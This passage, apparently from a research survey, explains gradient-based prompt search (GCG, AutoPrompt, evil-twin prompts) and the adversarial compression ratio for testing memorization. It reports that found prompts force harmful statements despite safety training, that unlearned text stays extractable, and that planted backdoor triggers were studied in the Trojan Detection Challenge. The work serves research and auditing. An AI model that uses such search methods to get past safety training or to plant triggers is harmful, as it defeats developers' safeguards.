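|V|ⁿ / |V|ᵐ = |V|ⁿ⁻ᵐ

of the possible targets of m tokens. For GPT-2, with n = 5 and m = 10, this is 50,257⁻⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. Including prompts of fewer than five tokens raises it by only about one part in 50,000. For single-token targets the bound excludes nothing, because there are as many one-token prompts as targets.

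The bound limits how many strings are reachable but doesn't determine which ones. Five-token prompts could reach 3.2 × 10²³ ten-token strings, far more than people have ever written. Almost all possible strings are gibberish, so every real ten-token sentence could be reachable under the bound, or none could. Only experiments with longer targets can show which is closer to true.

### Reaching a sentence with near certainty

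A few months earlier, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) had proposed a different definition of controllability in *Taming AI Bots*. They consider only "meaningful" sentences, which they define as those someone could assemble from pieces of text on the internet. They call a model controllable if, for each of these sentences, some starting point makes the model generate it with probability close to 1.

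This requirement is stricter for each target than Bhargava and colleagues' definition, because a token can rank first with a probability far below 1. But Soatto and colleagues do not require the model to produce gibberish.

In the first version of Soatto and colleagues' definition of controllability, the user chooses only the first token. No realistic model could satisfy this definition, because after each first token, at most one complete sentence can have a probability above one half. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens therefore allows at most 50,000 such sentences. They then let the user write a partial sentence or take turns with the model. They conclude that a well-trained model is controllable, but they assume without proof that every meaningful sentence has an input that leads to it.

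Bhargava and colleagues object that the restriction to meaningful text makes these results hard to use in practice. Soatto and colleagues themselves write that they cannot predict the reachable set from gibberish inputs. Token search often produces gibberish prompts, which the theory does not cover.

### Measurements on newer models

The single-token results come from models of 2023 and may not hold for current ones. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, measured reachable sets on newer models, but for properties of a whole reply, such as its length or formality, instead of exact tokens. They draw prompts at random from a chosen distribution and record which values of the property occur. If the property has N possible values, it takes

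m ≥ max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p))

samples to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, every value that a random prompt produces with probability p or more. With ten values and both p and δ at 0.05, 104 samples are enough.

Unlike a failed search, this method gives a guarantee about what it did not find, but only for the chosen distribution of prompts. It can miss the unusual effect of a rare string of tokens whose probability is below the threshold p. Finding every next token that at least one random prompt in a billion produces would take about 14 billion samples, with GPT-2's vocabulary and the same δ.

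In one test, Cheng and colleagues asked three models with three to four billion parameters to write stories of a given formality on a scale from 0 to 1. After each attempt, they told the model how far off it was. When the request contained no examples, none of the models covered the whole scale within five attempts. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it to within 0.1, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers and strings of a requested length.

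Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones covered more of the formality scale. Even the largest missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random values. These figures measure how well models follow ordinary requests. A search over prompts might reach values that the requests missed, so the figures are not evidence for or against the 2023 results on single tokens.

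## Target length and ordinary passages of text

The number of possible prompts limits how many longer targets are reachable, but it does not determine how often a search succeeds on ordinary sentences. Cherepanova and Zou (2024) measured that rate in *Talking Nonsense* on 800 targets, three quarters of them harmless.

### Eight hundred sentences

The targets were 200 texts from each of four collections: opening sentences of Wikipedia articles, news headlines, opening sentences of office emails, and the harmful statements on which Zou and colleagues had first tested GCG. The models were the chat versions of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna with 7 and 13 billion parameters, all from 2023. Every prompt had 20 tokens. GCG ran for 1,000 steps with 256 candidates per step, the same total per target as in the original experiment. Each search took about half an hour on an A100 graphics card.

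A search counted as a success if the model's greedy output contained the target, even if more text followed. Cherepanova and Zou seem to have applied this rule loosely, because two of the successes they print differ from the target by a word. In one of them, the output left out "competitive" from the phrase "a Ukrainian competitive rower". The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Model | Wikipedia | Headlines | Emails | Harmful statements |
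|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66 | 40 | 35 | 81 |
| Vicuna-13B | 71 | 44 | 35 | 77 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 40 | 29 | 20 | 55 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 30 | 13 | 13 | 42 |

With 200 targets, the margin of error is up to seven percentage points. The rates for harmful statements on the two smaller models are close to the 88 and 57 per cent that Zou and colleagues found. AutoPrompt again did worse than GCG, with a rate of 15 per cent for the Wikipedia sentences on LLaMA-2-7B.

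Harmful statements were the easiest targets for all four models, although both model families were trained to avoid such output. Cherepanova and Zou infer that this training may not extend to prompts so unlike ordinary language. But the collections also differ in style and predictability, so the effect of harmfulness can't be isolated from the table.

### Longer targets and longer prompts

For targets of up to 10 tokens, the success rate was 91 per cent on Vicuna-7B and 71 per cent on LLaMA-2-7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, it was below 20 per cent on Vicuna-7B and below 10 per cent on LLaMA-2-7B.

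Some decline in the success rate is inevitable as targets get longer, because each additional token can fail. If every token independently had the same chance of coming out right, a success rate of 71 per cent at ten tokens would imply about 97 per cent per token and 43 per cent at 25 tokens. For Vicuna-7B, the same calculation gives 79 per cent. The real rates were far lower, so tokens must be harder to force in a long target than in a short one.

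Cherepanova and Zou suggest that a meaningless prompt mainly influences the start of the output, since each later token also depends on the text generated so far, but this is doubtful. The prompt remains part of the input throughout, and the earlier words of an ordinary sentence should make the later ones easier to predict. Distance alone also seems to matter little. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) forced outputs by altering the vectors at the first positions of a text. On a model with 70 million parameters, this worked as well with 100 tokens of other text between the altered positions and the output as with none.

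A better explanation is that a prompt of fixed length has a limited capacity, which a longer target must spread over more tokens. Fort found that the longest target he could force was proportional to the number of positions he controlled:

t_max = κ · a,

where a is the number of positions and κ is a constant for each model. When he swapped real tokens instead of altering vectors, the small model needed about eight prompt tokens for each target token. GCG did much better than that on the chat models, where 20 prompt tokens were usually enough for a ten-token sentence, but those models were at least a hundred times larger.

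Increasing the prompt length from 20 to 30 tokens raised the success rate on LLaMA-2-7B from 40 to 67 per cent for Wikipedia sentences and from 29 to 47 per cent for headlines, as expected if capacity is the limit. With short targets, extra prompt tokens stop helping sooner. For targets averaging 8.4 tokens, *Evil twins are not that evil* reports that prompts of fewer than ten tokens were usually too short, while prompts of more than ten only added useless tokens.

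### Length or improbability

Improbable targets were also harder to force. Wikipedia sentences and harmful statements had the lowest average perplexity of the four collections and the highest success rates. Four collections are too few to establish a trend, and Cherepanova and Zou found no clear relationship between perplexity and success among individual targets. When they tried strings of random tokens of various lengths, they succeeded with fewer than 3 per cent.

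A target's length and improbability both add to its target loss, so their effects are hard to separate. A target of n tokens with an average loss of h per token before the search has a target loss of n·h, and the prompt has to remove most of this. A target of 10 tokens with an average loss of 5 starts at 50. One of 20 tokens with an average loss of 3 starts at 60, so it may be harder to force even though its tokens are more predictable. For the same reason, the free vectors of Kuratov and colleagues could force longer targets when the text came from books than when it was random.

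This could also explain why no trend appeared among individual targets. The first words of a text are hard to predict because they have little context, so short texts tend to have a higher average loss per token. A comparison based on average loss therefore groups short targets, which are easy to force, with improbable ones, which are hard to force. Comparing targets of equal length or using the total loss would avoid this problem.

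The random strings are better evidence that improbability matters, although the published success rate combines all lengths. That rate also fits the 46 per cent success rate that Bhargava and colleagues found for single tokens drawn from Falcon-7b's whole ranking. If each token succeeded independently at that rate, a string of five would succeed about 2 per cent of the time.

The clearest test of whether improbable targets are harder to force, regardless of length, is one that Cherepanova and Zou designed for another purpose. They used 60 sentences about Harry Potter as targets for LLaMA-2-7B and for a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the books. The sentences had a higher perplexity for the fine-tuned model, and the success rate fell from 66 per cent for the original model to 36 per cent. The targets were the same, so length cannot explain the drop. The result suggests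 that improbability itself makes a target harder to force, although the fine-tuning may have made the model harder to steer in other ways.

### Found prompts and a plain request

Cherepanova and Zou also compared the prompts found by the search with a natural one, "Repeat this sentence:" followed by the target. The table gives the average target loss per token for the two smaller models.

| Model and prompt | Wikipedia | Headlines | Emails | Harmful statements |
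|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, found prompt | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.48 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, request | 1.90 | 1.92 | 2.30 | 2.50 |
| Vicuna-7B, found prompt | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Vicuna-7B, request | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

For Wikipedia sentences on LLaMA-2-7B, these losses correspond to a typical probability of 0.55 per token after the found prompt and 0.15 after the request. LLaMA-2-13B showed the same pattern. On Vicuna-7B, the request did better than the found prompt, except for harmful statements.

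For LLaMA-2, GCG had 256,000 candidates with which to minimize the target loss, whereas nobody had tuned the wording of the request. A chat model may also open its reply with a remark of its own before it repeats the sentence, and the loss penalizes this because it is low only when the reply is likely to start with the target. The result therefore does not show that nonsense works better than language in general.

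The found prompts also had more meaning than they appeared to. On average, about two of a prompt's 20 tokens were shared with its target, and the number of shared tokens had almost no correlation with success (0.06). But counting only exact matches misses near copies. For the target headline "Manchester Airport building remains closed after crack appeared in wall at gate", the prompt contained "Airport building", "remain", "crack" and "Wall At Gate". Jones and colleagues' rule against copying would have excluded this prompt.

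### How easily a found prompt breaks

Removing or replacing one token at random stopped more than 70 per cent of the successful prompts from working. Changing two or more tokens broke over 90 per cent, and rearranging at least four broke over 95 per cent. Deleting all punctuation broke 97 per cent, but this is weak evidence about punctuation in particular, because the prompts for LLaMA-2 were full of it and deleting it usually removed several tokens at once.

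GCG does not optimize for robust prompts, because it computes the loss only for the exact sequence it is testing. For an auditor, this fragility means a user is very unlikely to type such a prompt by accident, and even a close approximation would probably fail.

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, the targets were completions that the model Pythia-6.9B had generated from Wikipedia text by greedy decoding. The researchers kept 208 ten-token prompts that reproduced their targets exactly. They could shorten 73 per cent of these prompts without changing the output, removing 2.6 tokens on average. About one token in five was therefore unnecessary, which is consistent with the finding that most random deletions break a prompt.

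They next tried 10,000 replacements for each token in the shortened prompts. On average, 303 replacements per token left the output unchanged, but the median was only 15. The tokens with many substitutes were mostly fillers, such as digits and word fragments, which had to be present but whose identity hardly mattered. Tokens with few substitutes usually had related ones, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".

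### Prompts that imitate other prompts

A found prompt can also imitate the general behaviour of a natural prompt instead of forcing one string. In *Prompts have evil twins*, the researchers sampled 100 outputs d₁, …, d₁₀₀ from a model after a natural prompt p* and searched for another prompt p under which these outputs were as probable as possible. They measured the difference between the two prompts by an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

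D = (1/100) Σ [log P(dᵢ | p*) − log P(dᵢ | p)].

The first term does not depend on p, so minimizing D means minimizing the summed target loss over 100 targets. GCG can do this without any other change.

They ran this search on Vicuna-7B for 100 ordinary instructions. GPT-4 also guessed each instruction from the 100 outputs. A search from arbitrary tokens did about as well as these guesses, and a search that started from GPT-4's guess improved on it for 92 per cent of the instructions. For "Describe the star formation process", D was 4.4 for the garbled prompt found by the search and 16.3 for GPT-4's guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?" A typical output of the original instruction was about 80 times less probable after the garbled prompt than after the instruction itself, and 12 million times less probable after the guess. The guess is a request for much the same information,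 so most of the gap probably comes from how the replies are worded.

The researchers then gave the twins found from GPT-4's guesses to other models and had GPT-4 rate how well each reply answered the original instruction. GPT-4 gave the top of three possible scores to 71 per cent of replies from Vicuna-7B itself, 75 per cent from Gemini Pro, 62 per cent from GPT-4 and 36 per cent from Claude 3 Haiku. Within the Pythia family, twins found on larger models worked well on smaller ones, but those found on smaller models worked less well on larger ones.

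Much of this transfer may come from readable words left in the prompts. One twin still contained "data model for a driver on a car", from which a capable model could guess the request. The test had no control with the same words scrambled, but Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) included one in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They started with a scrambled sentence, inserted special characters, and used a GCG-like search to change it until Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B could translate it back into the original. Five other models, including GPT-4o, then answered questions about the text. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent.

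| Text | Invented facts | Simple arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 88 |
| Scrambled | 54 | 27 |
| Found by the search | 80 | 54 |

The surviving words alone were enough for many answers, but the search added information that models outside the search could also use. Unreadable text can therefore carry meaning across models. However, Duan and colleagues searched explicitly for text that preserves meaning, so this may not hold for prompts found by minimizing the loss on one fixed string.

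They also fine-tuned models on instructions rewritten in this form, and the results were about as good as with the original instructions. This is weaker evidence, because Llama-3-8B scored 60.4 per cent on a test of common-sense questions when the instructions were left empty, compared with 57.9 per cent after training on the rewritten instructions and 53.0 per cent with the originals.

### Associations the model uses

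These results may mean that found prompts work through associations the model also uses for ordinary text. Cherepanova and Zou noticed that prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", though these words never occurred in the targets. Prompts for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". The search apparently found words that indicate the kind of text to expect.

The last token of a prompt matters most, and it often leads naturally into the output. *Evil twins are not that evil* measured how often pairs of neighbouring tokens appear in Pythia's training data. Most pairs inside the found prompts never occurred in it, but the pair of last prompt token and first output token was typically about as frequent as pairs in normal text.

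Changing a prompt token can also change the output in a related way. When the researchers replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one garbled prompt, the output changed from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". When a replacement changed a single word of the output, the new prompt token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in 59 per cent of cases. This tendency is modest, but it suggests that the prompts do not work only as indivisible codes.

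Natural prompts, like prompts found by search, contain many tokens that can be deleted without changing a model's output. On average, the researchers could delete 61 per cent of the tokens in the original Wikipedia prompts and still get the same output from Pythia. The last token was again the hardest to remove.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The other reading is that the search exploits inputs the model wasn't trained on, where its behaviour is a side effect of training on other text. The prompts Cherepanova and Zou found were about as improbable to LLaMA-2-7B as random strings. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) compared the internal units that different prompts activated in two OPT models, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, as the models answered the factual questions used to test AutoPrompt. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was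 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind, but only 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds (human-written, AutoPrompt and soft).

Kervadec and colleagues found that the units typical of AutoPrompt's prompts often responded to computer code and unusual symbols, but they identified only four such units in each model, too few for a general conclusion. They also found that AutoPrompt almost never produced a correct answer on untrained copies of the larger model, so the prompts depend on something the model learned in training, even if the training text contained nothing like them.

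*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) extended this work to 17 open models of up to three billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. It used the evil-twin search and measured each token's influence as the KL divergence caused by deleting it. One token, often a punctuation mark, usually had far more influence than the rest, and nouns were common among the other influential tokens. In one prompt, the final full stop scored 16.2 and the next most influential token scored 2.8. Natural prompts showed the same pattern.

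For two models whose training data were available, the prompts found by the search contained more rare tokens than natural prompts did. Melamed and colleagues suggest that tokens seldom seen in training may give the search a stronger signal. A simpler explanation is that most tokens in a vocabulary are rare and the target loss does not favour common ones. The unusual tokens also don't seem essential, since the evil-twin search did no worse when the researchers excluded the roughly 15,000 of 32,000 tokens that did not occur in a collection of English text.

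A simple classifier could distinguish found from natural prompts using only a few values of a model's internal activity. To test whether the found prompts relied on these values, Melamed and colleagues set them to zero and measured how much the model's ten most probable next tokens changed. In most layers, the change was about as large for natural prompts as for found ones, so the found prompts did not depend on these values more than natural prompts did.

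In the instruction-tuned models, a found prompt and its natural counterpart led to similar provisional predictions in the early layers. The predictions then diverged, and became similar again in the last few layers. Different internal activity can therefore lead to nearly the same output, and is not in itself a sign that the model reached that output by accident.

The two readings are compatible because a search keeps any token that lowers the loss, whether the token names the topic or merely has a useful side effect in that position. Some words in a found prompt may therefore reflect real associations, but an auditor has to test them by deletion or replacement, since their appearance is only a rough guide. In the Pythia experiment, the tokens that the researchers marked as looking important had a median of 2 working substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest.

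### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the target-length experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, so the success rates on ordinary passages cover only LLaMA-2 and Vicuna. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) tested gibberish on four newer models, including Qwen3.5-27B and OLMo-3-7B, but a language model wrote the prompts without a gradient search. The prompts failed to make the models always choose option A in multiple-choice questions, and the paper concludes that steering a model towards a highly specific output requires coherent language. That conclusion is too broad, because the GCG results show that gibberish fitted to a model by a search can force a specific sentence, at least on the older models.

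## The shortest prompt that reproduces a memorized text

With GCG, 20 prompt tokens were usually enough to make a 2023 chat model produce an ordinary ten-token sentence. A text that the model has memorized should need far fewer, because the prompt only has to identify the text and the model's weights can supply the rest. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) use this idea to test for memorization. They search for the shortest prompt that produces a text and compare the prompt's length with the text's.

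### The adversarial compression ratio

For a model M and a target y, let x* be the shortest prompt from which greedy decoding produces y exactly. The adversarial compression ratio is

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|,

where |y| and |x*| are the lengths in tokens. A text from the training data counts as memorized if its ratio is above 1. Suppose a quotation has 24 tokens and the shortest prompt that produces it has 6. The ratio is 24/6 = 4, so the quotation counts as memorized. If the shortest prompt had 30 tokens, the ratio would be 0.8 and the quotation would not count.

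In an example from Schwarzschild and colleagues, a four-token prompt was enough to produce the 12-token line "To be or not to be, that is the question", a ratio of 3 output tokens per prompt token. An obscure 26-token sentence needed a 45-token prompt, a ratio of 0.58.

The usual test of memorization gives the model the beginning of a training text and checks whether greedy decoding continues it exactly. A developer can defeat that test by instructing the model not to recite, even though the text is still in the weights. Allowing any prompt would solve this problem, but the prompt could then contain the whole text. The ratio of text length to prompt length is a compromise, since a prompt shorter than the text cannot contain all of it, though it can contain a large part. The search uses real tokens because a freely optimized vector can convey far more than a token, and comparing lengths would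 then mean little.

### How MiniPrompt searches for the shortest prompt

Schwarzschild and colleagues estimate the ratio with an algorithm called MiniPrompt, which runs GCG at one prompt length after another:

1. Start with five random tokens and a limit of 200 GCG steps.
2. Run GCG until the prompt produces the target or the steps run out.
3. After a success, save the prompt and start again from random tokens with one token fewer.
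4. After a failure, start again with five more tokens and a step limit 20 per cent higher.
5. Stop when the next length is no longer than one that has failed, or no shorter than one that has worked. Return the shortest prompt that worked.

For the 24-token quotation, the search could go as follows.

| Run | Prompt tokens | Step limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 200 | Failure |
| 2 | 10 | 240 | Success |
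| 3 | 9 | 240 | Success |
| 4 | 8 | 240 | Success |
| 5 | 7 | 240 | Success |
| 6 | 6 | 240 | Success |

The next length to try would be five, which has already failed, so MiniPrompt returns the six-token prompt. The six runs take at most 1,400 steps, and fewer in practice because successful runs end early.

A single failed run can end the search too soon. If run 5 had failed, the next length would have been 12, longer than the eight-token prompt already found, and MiniPrompt would have reported a ratio of 3. If GCG finds a working prompt in 80 per cent of the runs where one exists, the chance of five successes in a row, from ten tokens down to six, is only 33 per cent. GCG may also have missed a working prompt at five tokens, in which case the true ratio is higher than 4.

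Because GCG can miss shorter prompts, the length that MiniPrompt returns is an upper bound on the length of the shortest prompt, and the reported ratio is a lower bound on the true ratio. This hardly matters for a strongly memorized text, since a ratio reported as 3 instead of 4 is still above 1. But it matters for borderline texts. If a 20-token text has a 19-token prompt that GCG misses, the reported ratio is exactly 1 and the text does not count as memorized.

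The repeated runs also make the test slow. For models with fewer than seven billion parameters, testing a highly compressible text took a few minutes on one RTX A4000, a workstation graphics card, while testing a text that needed a very long prompt took up to about ten hours. Larger models took similar times on four of these cards.

Much of this time goes to texts that fail the test. Under the published rules, the search fails at eight prompt lengths, taking 3,300 steps, before it reaches a 45-token prompt for a 26-token sentence. If the goal were only to determine whether the ratio exceeds 1, the search could stop after the run at 25 tokens, or about 1,500 steps. The remaining steps only show how far below 1 the ratio is.

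### Quotations, encyclopedia sentences and unseen text

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the ratio on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data, a collection called the Pile, is public. They used four kinds of text:

- famous quotations, most of which occur many times in the training data
- random sentences from Wikipedia articles in the Pile
- sentences from Associated Press news articles of November 2023, published after the models' training
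- 100 strings of 3 to 17 random tokens.

On the version with 1.4 billion parameters, 47 per cent of the quotations had a ratio above 1, and their average ratio was 1.17. Some Wikipedia sentences also had a ratio above 1, typically formulaic ones that appear on many websites, such as "The Burton is a historic apartment building located at Indianapolis, Indiana." No news sentence or random string ever had a ratio above 1.

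With random search in place of GCG, MiniPrompt found slightly longer prompts but the same pattern across the four kinds of text. The differences between them are therefore not caused by gradients being more informative for famous texts.

The result for random strings was almost certain in advance, so it is not very informative. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000 times as many strings of a given length as there are shorter prompts. At most about one random string in 50,000 can therefore have a prompt shorter than itself, whatever the model has memorized.

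The news sentences are a better control, but they differ from quotations in ways that affect the ratio. They often contain names, places and figures that the prompt has to specify. A quotation is mostly common words in a balanced phrase, so a model may be able to complete it from a hint even if it has never seen it.

For a closer comparison, a side experiment used ChatGPT to paraphrase the 100 quotations. The average ratio fell from 1.17 to 0.68, and the share above 1 fell from 47 to 11 per cent. Schwarzschild and colleagues take this as a sign that the ratio measures memory for exact wording. But the Pile dates from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so most of the paraphrases were presumably not in the model's training data, and 11 per cent still passed. Some may have kept long stretches of the original wording. If they did not, up to about a quarter of the original quotations that passed might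 also have passed without being memorized.

The share of quotations with a compression ratio above 1 rose with model size across Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters, in line with earlier findings that larger models memorize more. Larger models are also better at predicting text they have not seen, which could explain part of the rise. Running the paraphrases on all four sizes would have shown how much of the rise this explains.

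### Models told or trained to forget

The ratio's main advantage should appear when a developer tries to hide or remove memorized text. Schwarzschild and colleagues tried three such cases.

In the simplest test, Llama-2-7B-chat was instructed not to give famous quotations, and it refused a plain request for one. MiniPrompt, which here searched only for tokens to add to the request, still found a few that made the model recite a particular quotation. Across five quotations, the paper reports an average compression ratio of 6.54 with the instruction and 4.74 without it. These labels are probably reversed, because the paper also says that the instruction made compression slightly harder. Either way, the quotations remained easy to elicit, as expected when the weights have not changed.

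These ratios are not comparable with those for Pythia because they count only the added tokens, even though the prompt already includes a request for a famous quotation. In the printed example without the instruction, two tokens were enough to produce a whole sentence, but one of them was the beginning of the sentence's first word.

For the second case, Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model from 2023, on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They then trained it to forget 5 per cent of the answers by gradient ascent, which changes the weights to make those answers less likely. After 16 steps, the model could no longer reproduce any of these answers word for word when asked the question, but MiniPrompt could still compress a considerable share of them. This suggests that the ratio detects traces of the answers that the ordinary test misses. Testing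 a copy of Phi-1.5 that had never seen those answers would have shown how many MiniPrompt could compress without the model having been trained on them.

The third case was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. Almost as many texts about Harry Potter were compressible after this training as before. The model also answered questions about the books correctly in Russian, and still assigned higher probability to true answers than to false ones. Cherepanova and Zou, using 20-token prompts, found that the training had a larger effect on the same kind of model. Both results indicate that much of the material survived, but they differ on how much harder it became to elicit.

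### A basketball player's remark from 2026

Schwarzschild and colleagues wrote that they had never seen the method compress text from outside the training data, and concluded that it was robust against false positives. Two years later, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reported a counterexample in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (2026).

They first ran the test on a line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", which was among the original quotations. On Llama 2 13B, GCG found a 14-token prompt for this 17-token target, a ratio of 1.21. They then tried a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, about three years after the model's release. It begins "You're allowed to think about the worst possible scenario" and continues that one then has to act. GCG found a 22-token prompt for this 23-token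 remark, a ratio of 1.05.

The prompt for Gretzky's line looks like gibberish and shares no words with it, but the prompt for Brunson's remark contains at least nine of the remark's words, including "worst", "think" and "possible scenario". The model mostly had to put them in order and fill the gaps. Even the four-token prompt for Hamlet's line contains "TOBE". The definition of the ratio does not forbid such copying.

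Cooper and colleagues had to change the released code before they could obtain either result. By the published definition, a prompt succeeds if greedy decoding produces the target. The code checks whether each target token ranks first when the model is given the correct earlier tokens. The two conditions are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but computers round slightly differently in the two calculations. Because the search stops at the first prompt that passes, a target token often leads the next-ranked token by a tiny margin, and rounding can reverse their order. In 16 runs, covering eight targets on each of two Llama 2 models, 11 prompts that the code marked as successful failed to produce the target. Cooper and colleagues do not claim that the figures published in 2024 contain this error, since they did not have the underlying results.

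They replaced the check with a requirement that the geometric mean of the target tokens' probabilities be at least 0.9, or equivalently that the average loss be at most 0.105 per token. The search over lengths stayed the same.

This condition does not guarantee an exact match. For a 23-token target, the total probability can be as low as 0.9²³, or about 9 per cent, and in that case up to three of the tokens could be less likely than another token at the same position. Cooper and colleagues do not state that greedy decoding from the 22-token prompt produces Brunson's remark. If it does not, and an exact match needs a 23-token prompt, the ratio falls to 1 and the remark fails the original test.

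The counterexample is therefore narrow. It consists of one remark, passes by one token, reuses many of the target's words and relies on a different success condition. It also does not show how often unseen text would pass. Still, it refutes the broad claim that the search cannot compress text from outside the training data, and the 11 per cent of paraphrases that passed in the original study are further evidence against that claim.

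### What a ratio above 1 still shows

If greedy decoding confirms the match, a ratio above 1 proves that the model can produce the text from a prompt with fewer tokens than the text contains. The rest of the information must come from the model's weights. But the weights contain general knowledge of language as well as memorized passages, and the ratio does not separate the two. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledged an extreme case in 2024, in which a chat model answers a short request to count to 1,000 with thousands of tokens. Nobody would call that memorization of a creative work, and they left such prompts outside the scope of the test.

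A threshold of 1 has no special meaning in information theory either. A token from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 can convey about 15 bits. Suppose a 24-token sentence the model has never seen takes 4 bits per token to specify, or 96 bits in all. Seven prompt tokens could in principle convey that much, for a ratio of 24/7, or about 3.4. Real prompts are much less efficient, which is why the ratio for ordinary text usually stays below 1.

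Schwarzschild and colleagues recognized that the test depends on this inefficiency. They wrote that the method must not compress language well in general, because it would then pick out predictable text instead of memorized text. A stronger search would find more of the memorized texts that GCG misses, but it would also push more unseen texts above 1. The same may happen as models improve.

High ratios are better evidence than low ones, especially if the prompt shares no words with the target. Cooper and colleagues suggest a penalty for copying, which would replace the prompt length in the ratio with

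|x*| + λ·o,

where o is the number of target tokens that the prompt reuses and λ is the cost of each. With nine reused tokens, any λ above 1/9 brings the ratio for Brunson's remark below 1, while the ratio for Gretzky's line stays at 1.21. They have not tested this penalty. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, use a cruder rule in a different kind of test, and discard a case if at least half of the expected answer already appears in the prompt in the same order.

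### A baseline of unseen text

Penalties deal only with copying. A more general fix is to run the same search on comparable texts that the model cannot have seen, and to count a text as memorized only if its ratio is unusually high compared with theirs. Anything that raises ratios without memorization, whether copying, predictability or a better optimizer, then raises the ratios of the unseen texts too.

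Cooper and colleagues illustrate the principle with prompts that ask a model to repeat a passage. OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model, repeated 70.1 per cent of passages from its training data and 70.6 per cent of newer ones. If they had tested only the training passages, the result could have been mistaken for evidence of massive memorization.

They propose a formal version, called a conformal test. If N unseen control texts have known scores, the p-value of a candidate text s is

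p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1).

A memorization claim is justified if p(s) is at most a false-positive rate chosen in advance. This test works for any score, including the adversarial compression ratio. Suppose an auditor runs MiniPrompt on 99 recent quotations as controls, and the five highest ratios are 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1. Two controls score at least as high as Gretzky's 1.21, so its p-value is 3/100 and it passes at the 5 per cent level. A quotation with a ratio of 1.05 would fail.

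The guarantee holds only if the controls come from the same kind of source as the candidates, have similar lengths and go through the same search on the same model. Schwarzschild and colleagues' controls did not meet these conditions. The controls were news sentences and random strings, which do not resemble famous quotations. The researchers also ran them only on Pythia, but drew their conclusions about forgetting from Llama 2 and Phi-1.5.

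Good controls are hard to find because new texts often quote old ones. In a related test on whole books, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Hunger Games* with a later novel in the series and had to remove that novel's quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". A control that the model has seen tends to raise the threshold, which makes the test more cautious. Running 99 controls at the worst-case ten hours each would also occupy one graphics card for 41 days, although an auditor could reuse them for every candidate of the same kind.

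The original study also used a threshold that took less compute to calculate, based on how much SMAZ, a compression program for short texts, could shrink each text. Many fewer texts counted as memorized under this threshold. But SMAZ is a much weaker model of language than an LLM, so its compression is a poor estimate of how well an LLM can predict a text without having memorized it.

Longer targets would also reduce chance matches. Cooper and colleagues gave the base version of OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages, 5,000 from its training data and 5,000 written later. Greedy decoding reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.5 per cent of the training passages and about 1.8 per cent of the later ones. It reproduced the next 50 tokens for 0.74 per cent of the training passages and almost none of the later ones, where the only match was text the model had already seen. The printed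 examples for the compression ratio are 12 to 26 tokens long, short enough that chance matches are still a concern.

The missing baseline matters less when researchers compare two versions of a model on the same texts, because they can learn something from a change in the ratio even if its absolute value is hard to interpret. It matters more in a copyright case, where a false claim of memorization could do serious damage. According to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026), the standard view in the field is that false claims are far worse than missed cases.

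Schwarzschild and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the 2026 objection. In an earlier article, *Rethinking LLM memorization* (2024), Schwarzschild left the choice of threshold open and wrote that the ratio should be one piece of evidence among several in court. That position is compatible with using unseen text as a baseline.

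## Recovering planted triggers and original prompts

MiniPrompt accepts any prompt that produces the text, because it only needs the prompt's length. Other investigations need one particular prompt. If someone has planted a trigger in a model, an auditor who knows its exact wording can look for the training data that planted it. If a model has produced something harmful, an investigator may want to know what the user typed. In these cases, finding a prompt that produces the exact text is not enough, because many other prompts may produce it too.

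### A contest with a thousand planted triggers

The Trojan Detection Challenge, which ran from July to November 2023, tested whether a search can find planted triggers. The organizers fine-tuned Pythia models to produce 100 target texts, each in response to any of ten triggers. Researchers call each of these 1,000 pairs of trigger and target a trojan or a backdoor. One trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap", and its target was a command that tampers with a system program.

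Entrants received all 100 targets, the triggers for 20 of them, and the model's weights from before and after the fine-tuning. For each of the other 80 targets, they submitted 20 predicted triggers of 5 to 50 tokens. The competition had one track for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and one for a model with 6.9 billion.

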